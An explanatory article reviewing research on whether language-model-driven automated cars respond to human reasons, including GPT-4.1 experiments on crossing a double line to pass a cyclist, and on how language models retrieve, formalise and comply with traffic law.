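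This leaves open whose reasons a car should track. Some moral theories hold that everyone has a reason to do whatever makes the world better. If so, a car could respond to good reasons without tracking the reasons of any particular person. *CARE-Drive* has the same problem, since its list of reasons combines the interests of passengers, cyclists, lawmakers and the general public.

### The same prompt with and without reasons

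Suryana and colleagues turned the tracking condition into a comparison between two decisions:

$$D^{(0)} = f(S, I(\varnothing, T, L)), \qquad D^{(+R)} = f(S, I(R, T, L))$$

$f$ is the model, and $S$ is the scene, made up of the image and facts such as speeds and distances. The instruction $I$ either includes the human reasons $R$ or leaves them out ($\varnothing$). $T$ specifies how the model should think, and $L$ limits the length of its explanation. The comparison shows whether adding $R$ changes the decision $D$ when everything else stays the same.

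The reasons are 13 categories from the interviews, including safety, obeying the rules, efficiency, comfort, fairness and environmental impact. In every prompt, avoiding physical harm takes priority, and the model must weigh the other reasons against one another. For $T$, the researchers either gave no instruction, told the model to reason step by step, or told it to compare the benefits and risks of two branches, staying behind and overtaking. They ran each setting 30 times because a model can answer the same prompt differently. The table gives the number of runs in which each model overtook.

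| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, two branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, the models never overtook, even when instructed to reason step by step or compare the branches. With the reasons and either of these instructions, GPT-4.1 overtook in 30 of 30 runs. The smallest model, nano, changed its choice much less often. In the next round, the researchers checked 360 of GPT-4.1's explanations, and all of them described crossing the line as illegal.

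They then kept GPT-4.1 with the two-branch prompt and studied a scene with an oncoming car. They varied the time to collision with that car from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, measured from when the automated car is in the opposite lane. They also varied whether another vehicle was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, whether the car had been following the cyclist for 12, 18 or 24 seconds, and whether the model could explain itself at any length or was asked for a few sentences. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times.

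### What changed the decision

The researchers summarised the 3,600 answers with a logit model, the type of formula that Xu and colleagues fitted to GPT-4's crash choices. It adds up a score

$$z = -1.953 + 3.015\,t + 1.330\,B - 0.872\,U - 0.049\,F - 4.184\,L$$

and converts the score into a probability of overtaking, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The time to collision $t$ runs from 0 for 1.7 seconds to 1 for 8.5 seconds, and the following time $F$ runs from 0 for 12 seconds to 1 for 24. The other three variables are either 0 or 1. $B$ is 1 if there is a vehicle behind, $U$ is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and $L$ is 1 if the prompt asks for a short explanation.

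Suppose the oncoming car is 8.5 seconds away, another vehicle is behind, the passenger is in no hurry, and the car has been following the cyclist for 12 seconds. With no limit on the explanation's length, $z$ is −1.953 + 3.015 + 1.330, or 2.392, which gives a 92 per cent chance of overtaking. If the prompt limits it to a few sentences, $z$ falls to −1.792 and the chance drops to 14 per cent.

That is close to the 12 per cent that the formula gives for a car with only 1.7 seconds to spare, no vehicle behind and no limit on the length of its explanation. Asking for a short answer therefore cancels nearly all the effect of a much larger safety margin and a vehicle behind. The length of the answer had a larger effect than any feature of the road or the passenger.

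Overtaking was less likely when the passenger was in a hurry. In the first case above, the hurry lowers the chance from 92 to 82 per cent. The researchers had expected the opposite, and in Bao and colleagues' merging test a hurry made models more likely to force their way in. By the experts' principle, the passenger's convenience alone shouldn't justify breaking the rule, so a model could reasonably ignore the hurry, but it is hard to see why lateness should count against overtaking. GPT-4.1 may have learned to associate haste with accidents, though the experiment can't show that.

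The time spent behind the cyclist made no detectable difference, although the cyclist's discomfort was one of the experts' reasons for passing. This was a weak test of whether that discomfort affects the model's response. The researchers put the start of discomfort at about 10 seconds, and the shortest time they tested was 12 seconds, so the model could have treated all three times as too long.

The formula only roughly summarises the answers. For a car with 8.5 seconds to spare and nobody behind, after 24 seconds of following the cyclist, it predicts overtaking in 73 per cent of runs with unlimited explanations, but GPT-4.1 had overtaken in 93 per cent of runs under those conditions in an earlier round. At 1.7 seconds with a vehicle behind, it predicts 35 per cent, but the observed rates at that margin were near zero. With longer following times, overtaking also levelled off or fell at the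 largest safety margins. The formula can't reproduce this pattern because it uses a fixed effect for each extra second.

### Was GPT-4.1 responding to the reasons?

Adding the reasons to the prompt clearly changed GPT-4.1's choice. In their discussion, Suryana and colleagues decline to claim that the reasons caused the change. They could have claimed that the added text as a whole caused it, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same, but the comparison can't establish that the model weighed the reasons.

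A simpler explanation is that the model read the prompt with reasons as permission to break the law. That prompt included an instruction to weigh legality against considerations such as comfort and efficiency, which implies that they can outweigh it. A model that inferred it could cross the double line when the oncoming lane was empty would also overtake in 30 of 30 runs.

The researchers always included all 13 reasons together, so they can't tell which ones mattered. Two more prompts would help separate the explanations: one that lists the same reasons but makes the law binding, and one that permits breaking the law without listing any reasons. The researchers could also edit the model's written reasoning and see whether the car's path changes. The larger experiment had no version without the reasons, so it doesn't show whether the reasons made GPT-4.1 more sensitive to traffic.

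When selecting the prompt, the researchers treated overtaking as the correct answer and kept the settings that produced it most reliably. The high agreement with the experts in the original scene is therefore partly a result of that selection. The second round, which compared the two remaining prompts in three scenes, makes this effect clearer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 overtook.

| Scene | Step by step, no limit | Two branches, no limit | Step by step, short | Two branches, short |
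|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50% | 77% | 97% | 97% |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds away | 30% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Vehicle behind, none oncoming | 17% | 40% | 10% | 3% |

Suryana and colleagues counted overtaking as agreement with the experts in all three scenes, and they chose the two-branch prompt largely for its 93 per cent agreement in the scene with an oncoming car. But the experts had judged a scene with an empty oncoming lane, and at least one made a clear lane a condition for overtaking. If the car should stay behind the cyclist when another car is coming, the step-by-step prompt did much better in that scene. Overtaking with 8.5 seconds to spare isn't what the experts had recommended, but it isn't necessarily reckless, since the researchers cite a study of real drivers who passed cyclists with an average of 3.3 seconds.

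The effect of a vehicle behind is also inconsistent. With the two-branch prompt and no limit on length, a vehicle behind reduced overtaking from 77 to 40 per cent when the oncoming lane was empty. In the larger experiment, which always had an oncoming car, it multiplied the odds of overtaking by 3.8. The researchers attribute that increase to social pressure from the driver behind, but that pressure should be at least as strong when the oncoming lane is empty and the car still doesn't pass.

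GPT-4.1's decisions about passing the cyclist changed with the length of the explanation requested, which should have no bearing on them. With the two-branch prompt, asking for a few sentences rather than a longer answer raised overtaking from 77 to 97 per cent on the empty road and lowered it from 93 per cent to zero with an oncoming car. In both scenes, the short answers fit the experts' advice better. But with a vehicle behind and nothing coming, the model passed in only 3 per cent of short-answer runs, although the oncoming lane was as clear as on the empty road. In the larger experiment, most of the overtaking came with long answers.

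According to the methods section, the first round allowed explanations of unlimited length, but according to the results section, it limited them to a few sentences. The results section is probably right. In the second round, the model with the step-by-step prompt overtook in 29 of 30 runs of the same scene when explanations were short, but in only half when they were unlimited. At that lower rate, it would overtake in all 30 runs about once in a billion attempts. The first round's 30 out of 30 therefore probably comes from short explanations, whereas the formula's 92 per cent applies only to long ones.

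All 3,600 answers in the larger experiment also concern the same oncoming-car scene and use the same wording of the reasons. The low p-values for most effects suggest that the effects would recur if someone ran the same prompts again, but they don't show how GPT-4.1 would answer about another road or with a differently worded list of reasons.

### The simulator check

In a small closed-loop check, Suryana and colleagues let GPT-4.1 make the decision for a simulated car in CARLA. The car matched the cyclist's speed while it waited. The researchers queried the model twice for each decision and planned a third query to break ties, but the two answers always agreed. The car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind the cyclist when another car was coming.

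They regard this as a match with their earlier results. It does match the second round's short answers, the format they used here to save time. With long answers, though, the same prompt had produced a decision to overtake in 28 of 30 runs with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away. The check shows that a simulated car can carry out the model's decisions. It adds little evidence that the model tracks reasons, because it covered only two scenes and the prompt always included the reasons.

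The time saved by short answers also matters. With the two-branch prompt, short answers took about 4 to 6 seconds and long ones about 17 to 20, by which time the oncoming car would probably have gone past. Long answers, which produced most of the overtaking in traffic, were therefore too slow to use while driving.

Even a better test of this kind would cover only the tracking condition. In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), Suryana concludes from simulator experiments with human drivers that behavioural data can capture aspects of tracking, but that tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) therefore combined driving measurements with drivers' own perceptions of control. One proposition in Suryana's dissertation is that nobody will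 ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

### Is a car that breaks the law for good reasons better aligned?

One argument for letting an automated car cross the line is that traffic law leaves room for judgement, as Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics of automated vehicles*. A driver may go through a red light to make way for an ambulance, and the police don't prosecute every minor breach. Strict compliance may not always be the safest course, so they argue that an automated car should be able to break a rule when this lowers the overall risk of harm. If the car refuses to pass the cyclist, an impatient driver may also take over and cross the line anyway, as several experts expected.

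But this argument supports a narrower exception than many of the experts wanted. Reed and colleagues would allow a breach that reduces danger, whereas many of the experts' reasons concerned comfort and traffic flow. Unless being followed puts the cyclist at risk, overtaking adds some danger of a head-on collision, mainly for the sake of convenience.

One reason not to overtake is that a double line can warn of a danger the driver cannot see. The oncoming lane may look empty because a bend or a crest hides an approaching car. According to Suryana, Calvert and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the interview study, the description given to the experts stated that no safe passing zone was visible. Suppose the car passes at 40 kilometres an hour, pulling out 10 metres behind the cyclist and returning 10 metres ahead. Including the lengths of the car and the bicycle, it must gain about 26 metres on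 the cyclist at a relative speed of 7.5 metres per second, which takes about 3.5 seconds. In that time, the car and an oncoming vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour together cover almost 90 metres. If the driver or camera can see less road than that, the line provides information about the road ahead that they lack.

Other drivers rely on the line too. Reed and colleagues stress that automated cars must be predictable. They cite a study in which automated cars were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven cars to be struck from behind, probably in part because of where and when they stopped. An exception in software also differs from one driver's lapse because every car with the same software may repeat it. Each car's records could then support a prosecution or a claim for damages.

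Another objection is that eighteen experts can advise on a traffic rule but have no mandate to suspend it. Reed and colleagues propose that public authorities, with input from citizens, define the goals that guide a car's decisions in such cases.

Lawmakers can also write the exception into the rule. In Britain, drivers may cross double white lines to overtake a bicycle when it is safe, according to *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021). One of the interviewed experts said the cyclist must also be travelling below 10 miles an hour. The cyclist in *CARE-Drive* travels at about 8 miles an hour, so in Britain the car could lawfully cross the lines to overtake, as the experts recommended.

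A car would still have to recognise the line before applying the exception. In road tests described in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, a BMW's lane-change assistant did not treat double centre lines differently and would cross one. Even so, a written exception is easier to check than a general permission to weigh reasons, and on this evidence GPT-4.1 isn't ready for that permission. Whether it would cross the line depended more on how long an explanation it could write than on how close the oncoming car was.

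## Getting a language model to follow traffic law

To obey traffic law, an automated car has to work out what the law requires in each scene. Engineers mainly use language models for this either to look up the relevant rules while the car is driving or to help translate the traffic code in advance into requirements that other software checks. Both approaches have worked on small sets of rules. Most of the evidence comes from written scenarios, recorded drives and simulation, with a little from real roads.

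### Why traffic law is hard to program

Traffic law relies on drivers' judgement to fill its gaps. Rule 126 of Britain's Highway Code is about leaving enough room to stop safely if the vehicle ahead slows down, given the conditions. A program needs a number of metres. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, calculate the required distance $s$ as

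$$s = s_0 \times \max(m_1, m_2, m_3, m_4)$$

Here $s_0$ is the distance the car needs to stop in normal conditions, and the four multipliers reflect the traffic, the visibility, the road condition and the type of vehicle. Suppose the normal distance is 20 metres, a wet road doubles it and fog raises it by half. The formula uses only the larger multiplier, so the car must leave 40 metres. Multiplying the two factors together would have required 60 metres, so the engineers' choice of how to read the law determines whether a car that leaves 50 metres is lawful.

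Exceptions are another difficulty. In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but usually not if the bus is on the other side of a divided road. Rules also vary by place. A driver may generally turn right at a red light in Boston but not in Singapore.

Many duties depend on what other people do. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on overtaking that takes effect when the vehicle ahead signals a left turn. The duty to yield at a crossing can also depend on a pedestrian's intention, which no camera can measure directly. Several provisions can apply at once. For example, the legality of a left turn may depend on the signal, the road markings and who has right of way. A legislature can also change any of these rules from a set date.

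### Looking up the rule

Only a few traffic rules apply to a car at any moment, so a system can search the traffic code for those rules and give them to a language model. Engineers call this retrieval. In *Driving with Regulation*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a system for Boston using GPT-4o. Its library contained parts of the city's traffic rules, the state's traffic law and the state driver's manual, along with twelve court cases and ten unwritten norms.

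One of the 30 written test scenarios involves a stopped school bus on a divided road. In actual driving, GPT-4o would first describe the scene from camera images and condense the description into a search query, but here the researchers supplied the scene as text.

A retrieval agent then converts the query and every paragraph in the library into lists of numbers that are close together when passages have similar meanings. It selects the closest paragraphs, repeats the search among their sentences and keeps the best five. Here it found a passage in the driver's manual that allows drivers to pass the bus on a divided road.

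A second agent, also based on GPT-4o, discards rules that don't apply and sorts the rest into binding duties and safety advice. It then labels each candidate action compliant if the action breaks no duty, and safe if the action also follows the advice. The agent labeled continuing at constant speed both compliant and safe, so the car may pass the bus.

Without the retrieved text, GPT-4o judged the same action to be unlawful and unsafe, presumably because it applied the general duty to stop. That judgment would have been right on an undivided road with the bus's lights flashing, so the decision depends on whether the scene description mentions that the road is divided. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of the field, instead illustrates the system with the general rule, under which the car should stop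 for a bus with flashing lights. But the published list of actions doesn't include stopping. The car can turn, change lanes, or go forward at a constant, higher or lower speed, so the closest it could come to stopping is to slow down.

Mistakes about school buses also happen on real roads. Jian and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by the US road-safety regulator into how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses, and a recall over violations.

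Retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 82 to 100 per cent across 76 pairs of scenarios and actions. The share of scenarios the system decided correctly rose from 76 to 100 per cent. It was also right in 32 of 35 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives.

The perfect scores are weak evidence of how often the system would miss a rule in traffic. Cai and colleagues drew their written scenarios from Boston's regulations and driving manual, which were also the main sources for the library, so the library probably contained the rule each scenario needed. It held only two articles of the city's rules and twelve sections of state law, so it might lack a rule needed in ordinary driving.

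The line between legal duty and advice is also uncertain. In one scenario, the car is on the through road at a T-junction without signs. The system retrieved a sentence from the manual telling drivers to make sure, even when they have the legal right of way, that the other driver is yielding. It judged driving on at constant speed to be unlawful as well as unsafe. The researchers must have counted that as correct, since the system scored 100 per cent, but the manual's sentence reads like advice.

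Cai and colleagues also ran the system in a car on the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles, using California's rules. A human drove, and the system's decisions did not affect the car. They report strong performance but no error rate. The two agents took an average of 2 seconds to give a verdict with an explanation, or 0.67 seconds to give one with only the rule numbers. At 40 kilometres an hour, the car covers 22 metres in 2 seconds and 7 metres in 0.67 seconds. The researchers therefore propose using the system for general decisions, made about once a second, and leaving steering and braking to faster software.

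With this design, nobody checks the model's reading of a rule before the car acts on it. An engineer can use the rule numbers to audit the decision later, but can't tell from them whether the search missed a relevant rule or the scene description left out a barrier.

### A red light in temporal logic

If engineers translate the rules before the car drives, people have time to check the result. One common target is temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen over time. A basic red-light rule could be

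$$\mathbf{G}\big((r \wedge b) \rightarrow (b \;\mathbf{W}\; \neg r)\big)$$

$r$ means that the light is red, and $b$ means that the car is behind the stop line. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", $\rightarrow$ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too", and $\neg$ means "not". $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally") means that the whole statement must hold at every moment of the drive. $\mathbf{W}$ ("weak until") means that the left side must stay true until the right side becomes true, or indefinitely if it never does. The full formula means that whenever the light is red and the car is behind the line, the car must stay behind the line until the light is no longer red.

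A program can test this against a recording of a drive. If the light is red from second 1 to second 4 and green at second 5, a car that crosses the line at second 5 passes, but one that crosses at second 3 fails because $b$ becomes false while $r$ is still true.

A small change in the formula can produce a wrong rule. The ordinary "until" operator also requires its right side to become true eventually, so a car correctly waiting at a light stuck on red would violate the rule. Even under the version above, a car that is one metre from the line at full speed when the light turns red violates the rule, although no brakes could stop it in time. A realistic rule must therefore include the amber phase. In Boston it also needs an exception for turning right on red.

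Some rules depend on a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead. For these, signal temporal logic can measure how well a car complied. If the gap at time $t$ is $d_t$ and the required gap is $d_{\min}$, the score for the drive is

$$\rho = \min_t \,(d_t - d_{\min})$$

A car that must keep a 40-metre gap but at one point leaves only 37 metres scores −3, so the size of the score distinguishes a slight lapse from tailgating. But the score depends on correct measurements. Similarly, if the camera software mistakes a red light for green, $r$ is false and a car that runs the light still satisfies the formula.

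Manas and colleagues report that researchers have written logical formulas for German motorway rules and for junctions, but that encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that most start with a small part of it. They also describe a proposal to rewrite the law first as structured English and then as logic, with diagrams that lawyers can check. Language models could do some of this writing, but a lawyer would still need to read the result.

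### Turning 310 provisions into driving requirements

Jian and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to extract requirements from Chinese traffic law. The model produces short instructions in words rather than logical formulas, so it automates only part of the translation.

The researchers split four national laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one kind of scene. They arranged 227 scene labels in a tree, so that "T-intersection", for example, comes under "intersection", which comes under "road". For every provision and label, they asked the model whether the provision described a scene with that feature. To help the model recognise where each label belonged, they trained a string of 20 artificial tokens for that label and added it to the question. They did not retrain the model itself.

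Once each provision has its labels, finding the law for a scene is a comparison of two sets. If $K$ is the set of labels on a provision and $Q$ the set of labels on the scene, the provision applies when

$$K \subseteq Q$$

which means that every label in $K$ is also in $Q$. A provision labelled "work zone" and "urban road" applies only to scenes with both. The model then looks for words such as "should" and "not allowed", and sorts the required behaviour into things the car must do and things it must not do.

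The table compares four ways of labelling the provisions. Recall is the share of correct labels that the method found, precision is the share of its labels that were correct, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Model with ordinary retrieval | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
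| Model with a trained string for each label | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

On its own, the model applied far too many labels. When a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk", probably because these things tend to occur together. After fine-tuning, it applied too few labels and missed most of the correct ones.

Even with the trained strings, about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Because the system compares sets of labels, a wrong label can make it miss a rule. If a provision on traffic lights has a false "crosswalk" label, the system won't retrieve it at a light without a crosswalk. A missing label makes the provision apply too widely.

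The researchers then tested the extracted requirements on OnSite, a public collection of 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios. They merged stretches of road with the same labels, which left 896 distinct cases, and wrote the correct requirements for each by hand. They scored the system with F1, based on how many words its answers shared with theirs. It scored 0.73 for things the car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best rival methods. Jian and colleagues call these relative gains of 36.9 and 38.2 per cent, but those figures are differences in percentage points, and the scores roughly doubled.

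Word overlap is a weak test of legal accuracy. "Overtake on the left" and "overtake on the right" share three of their four words, which gives an F1 of 0.75, about the same as the system's average. A correct answer in different words could also score low. The system scored 0.59 and 0.70 on a measure of similarity in meaning, but neither measure counts how many requirements would make a car break the law.

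The same model did well on Chinese driving exam questions, which are worded much like the law, but on its own it scored only 0.23 and 0.15 at deriving requirements from scenes. Given a three-lane freeway with a solid white line, it reasoned mainly from the word "freeway". A high exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model can apply traffic law to a road scene.

In a closed-loop test on real roads, Jian and colleagues installed a compliance monitor based on their method in the cars of 20 teams at a national self-driving competition. The cars reacted to virtual traffic in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles or pedestrians on marked crossings, and 17 of the 20 crossed lane markings illegally. These rates don't represent ordinary driving, and the paper doesn't describe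 the systems as using language models. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, but checking the violations it flagged wouldn't reveal any it missed.

### One agent writes the rule, another judges it

Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026), in *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, have language models translate traffic rules into logic that a computer can run. A coding agent receives a rule in plain English and a list of facts it may use, such as a road user's speed or distance from a crossing, and writes a program. A judging agent checks whether the program means the same as the rule, and ordinary software (a compiler) checks the syntax. If either check fails, the coding agent gets the criticism and tries again.

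One rule allows pedestrians on the road only within 5 metres of a crossing. The resulting program counts a pedestrian as compliant if they are off the road or close enough to a crossing. It works with probabilities because sensors and maps are imprecise. If a person has a 0.9 probability of being on the road and, independently, a 0.6 probability of being within 5 metres of a crossing, the probability of a violation is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, and the probability of compliance is 0.64.

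The researchers tried five models on seven rules and compared the judging agent's verdicts with human ones.

| Model | Programs accepted at first attempt | Programs accepted in the end | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 7 | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 7 | 75% |
| Qwen3 27B | 2 | 6 | 52% |

One of Gemma's seven final programs was wrong, although it had passed the judge and the compiler. A compiler can't catch a well-formed program that expresses the wrong rule, and a judge may make the same mistake as the coder, especially if both are the same model. With the strongest models, every final program was correct, but seven rules are too few to estimate how often these models would fail on a whole traffic code.

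The rules were also much easier than real legislation. The researchers wrote them in one to three sentences each, with exact limits such as 25 kilometres an hour for cyclists, so the agents never had to decide what "safe" means. The list of available facts doesn't include traffic lights, so the agents couldn't have written the red-light rule. The judge's instructions are to accept a reasonable approximation when the list lacks a needed fact.

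Kohaut and colleagues use the programs to predict how other road users will move, not to plan the car's own path. In an open-loop test on recorded drives, they took three existing prediction systems and gave more weight to the predicted paths that obeyed the rules. Doing this in every scene made all three systems less accurate. When they used a trained filter to choose where to apply the rules, the main error measure fell by 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, with larger gains in the scenes that the systems had predicted worst. A planner that assumed all other road users obeyed these seven rules would therefore often mispredict their movements.

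### How often do models get the rules wrong?

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about traffic rules in five countries. This open-loop test used images from the CARLA simulator. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best model and one of the smallest. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

| What the question involves | GPT-5 pro | Qwen3-VL 2B |
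|---|---|---|
| A single rule | 87 | 62 |
| Several fixed rules, such as signs and speed limits | 84 | 59 |
| Several rules that depend on other road users | 72 | 57 |
| Both kinds together | 70 | 53 |
| Rules that conflict | 44 | 25 |

Thirty human drivers answered more than 98 per cent of a sample of the questions correctly. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the small model, which is the same size as the one NVIDIA designed to run on board, did no better than chance on questions where two rules conflict. Those questions have a right answer only if one rule outranks the other. Ma and colleagues cite Chinese law for the ranking, although their questions cover five countries.

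Trouble reading the images explains little of this. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5 pro's score on conflicting rules rose only from 44 to 47 per cent. Retrieval didn't help much either. It added about 3 to 5 percentage points on average for five of the smaller models, which were already prompted to reason step by step. That is far below the 18 points in the Boston test, perhaps because these models were weaker, or because Cai and colleagues drew their scenarios from the documents in their library. Training on the benchmark's own questions helped much more, but the best model still reached only 60 per cent on conflicting rules.

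Models also make errors in perception. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), F1 scores for detecting traffic lights ranged from 0.61 to 0.90. Errors at different stages also compound. If errors are independent, a system that sees the scene correctly 90 per cent of the time, finds the right rule 95 per cent of the time and reads it correctly 90 per cent of the time will get all three right only 77 per cent of the time.

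A high average score can also hide complete failure on one type of rule. Dagda and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language-action model to imitate an automated driver in CARLA, then checked its chosen actions against Highway Code rules on speed, following distance and yielding. The model passed 92.9 per cent of the checks but failed every one on yielding to pedestrians. It met the speed requirement on icy roads only 43.6 per cent of the time, which the researchers attribute to demonstrations that didn't always follow the rules.

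After further training that rewarded compliance, the best version passed 97.6 per cent of all checks and every yielding check. This is a large improvement, but the yielding check only measures whether the car begins to slow down, not whether it lets the pedestrian cross. The researchers used the same checks for training and testing. Another vision-language model identified what was in each image for the checking program, so the yielding check was not applied if that model missed a pedestrian. The test was also open-loop, meaning that the driving model's decisions did not affect what happened next.

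Closed-loop tests gave similar results. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tested 17 planners in simulated scenes built around particular traffic signs and found that they systematically failed to obey the signs, which the usual measures of driving performance did not show.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally, but not to obey traffic law perfectly. The Act defines "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must also issue a Statement of Safety Principles that aims for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

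This standard doesn't resolve the vagueness of traffic law. British courts already judge careless driving by what they would expect of a competent and careful driver, but they can decide each case after hearing the facts, while an engineer needs an answer before the car sets off. The standard allows for context more fully than a fixed formula for following distance can, but it doesn't define the score a model needs to pass.

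None of the scores above shows whether a car would meet the standard of a careful and competent driver. To interpret a pass rate of 97.6 per cent, a regulator would need to know how careful and competent people do on the same checks, and which checks the car fails. A driver who obeyed every speed limit but never slowed for pedestrians would not be careful, whatever their average score. Ma and colleagues' test includes human drivers for comparison, but it only covers answering questions.

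The Statement of Safety Principles was still a draft in September 2026, when the industry association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Besides compliance with traffic rules, the draft's expectations include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK supports the draft as a foundation for regulation. Members of Parliament have since debated the safety of automated vehicles (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 27 November 2026).

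The principles are meant to guide both the initial approval of vehicles and their monitoring in service. An onboard monitor like the one at the Chinese competition could supply some of the evidence, but regulators would first have to check that it translates the law correctly. Otherwise the car and its monitor could contain the same error about a rule, and the monitor would not record the violation.

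## Designing for situations where values conflict

A dog runs onto a suburban road in front of an automated car, which brakes hard but can't stop in time. The car can stay in its lane and injure the dog, swerve right and hit the roadside barrier, or swerve left into the oncoming lane, where another automated car might make room. This example comes from AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an article by five researchers who want developers to set the priorities behind such choices before a car is on the road.

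In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose that developers search for situations in which values conflict, rank the values, and specify when the car must leave the decision to someone else. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

### What counts as a conflict

Rakow and colleagues turn each value into a goal that an action can meet or fail. The table applies this to the dog example, with three goals chosen for illustration. We assume the car is moving slowly enough that its passengers would be safe if it hit the barrier.

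| Action | Keep people safe | Spare the dog | Avoid damage to property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and stay in lane | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brake and steer into the barrier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swerve into the oncoming lane | Only if the other car makes room | Yes | Only if the other car makes room |

No action is certain to meet all three goals, so the car faces a value conflict. If $A$ is the set of available actions, $G$ the set of goals, and $W$ the set of situations that the car considers possible, a simplified definition is

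$$\forall a \in A \;\; \exists w \in W \;\; \exists g \in G : \; a \text{ fails } g \text{ in } w$$

In words, every action fails at least one goal in at least one situation that the car can't rule out.

Whether there is a conflict therefore depends on what the car believes. If the oncoming car sends a message that it is pulling over, the first car can rule out the possibility that it won't, and swerving then meets all three goals. Missing a real conflict is more dangerous than seeing one that exists only in the car's beliefs, because a car that wrongly assumes the other will make room will swerve into its path.

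The underlying model comes from *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), which studies conflicts between two road users. In its example, car A needs to change lanes to get round an obstacle while car B approaches from behind. A's radar indicates that B is fast, but its laser sensor indicates that B is slow. The cars first share what they observe, then what they plan to do, then their goals. If B reports that it is fast and won't brake, A can plan to pull out behind it. If sharing information doesn't help, the cars negotiate over which goals to give up. Avoiding a collision has the highest priority, and B's goal of keeping its speed takes priority over A's goal of changing lanes at once, because B is in the fast lane.

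The dog can't negotiate, so Rakow and colleagues add an imaginary agent, E, whose goals are the car's moral and social obligations. They then treat a value conflict as a conflict between the car and E. Unlike another driver, E can't get in the car's way, so the car can always ignore it. The researchers ask how often a car can ignore E before it counts as misaligned, but they don't give a general answer.

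They also define a conflict as a situation with no dominant strategy, meaning that no option does better than all the others. Once someone has ranked the goals, a situation can meet the first definition without meeting the second. If people come first, the dog second and property third, steering into the barrier is the best choice, although the car still damages the barrier. A developer can use the first definition to find situations that need a ranking, and the second to find those where the car still lacks one.

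### A domain defined by values

Engineers already limit automated driving to a car's operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive itself safely, such as certain road types, weather and lighting. According to Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, a car outside this domain should refuse to start driving itself or promptly begin a safe fallback, such as a manoeuvre that brings it to a low-risk state.

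Rakow and colleagues propose adding values to these limits. A value-aligned operational design domain specifies which goals the car may sacrifice on its own and how they rank. It also lists the conditions for entering the domain, staying in it and leaving it, with the confidence the car needs in each condition. The exit conditions include who takes over. One car can have several such domains. For example, arriving on time might outrank saving fuel on a trip to an important meeting, and the order might be reversed on a leisure trip.

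Their worked example is a highway journey. The car may balance lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic as long as it is in normal highway traffic, is heading for the agreed destination and doesn't plan to leave the highway within 30 seconds. It may start doing so only if it doesn't plan to leave within 60 seconds. The longer limit presumably keeps the car from starting and then having to stop almost at once.

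The driver in this example accepts a journey up to 20 per cent longer than normal, so the limit for a 60-minute trip is 72 minutes. If the car estimates an 80 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, it carries on, but at 85 per cent it must ask the driver what to do. If it estimates a 70 per cent chance that it has to leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

| Settled at design time | Left to the moment of driving |
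|---|---|
| Which goals count, and any ranking among them | Which goals the scene puts at risk |
| Entry and exit conditions, and the confidence each requires | Whether the conditions hold |
| Which goals the car may trade against one another | How to trade off goals without a ranking |
| Who takes over, and a fallback if nobody does | When to ask, and how to explain the problem |

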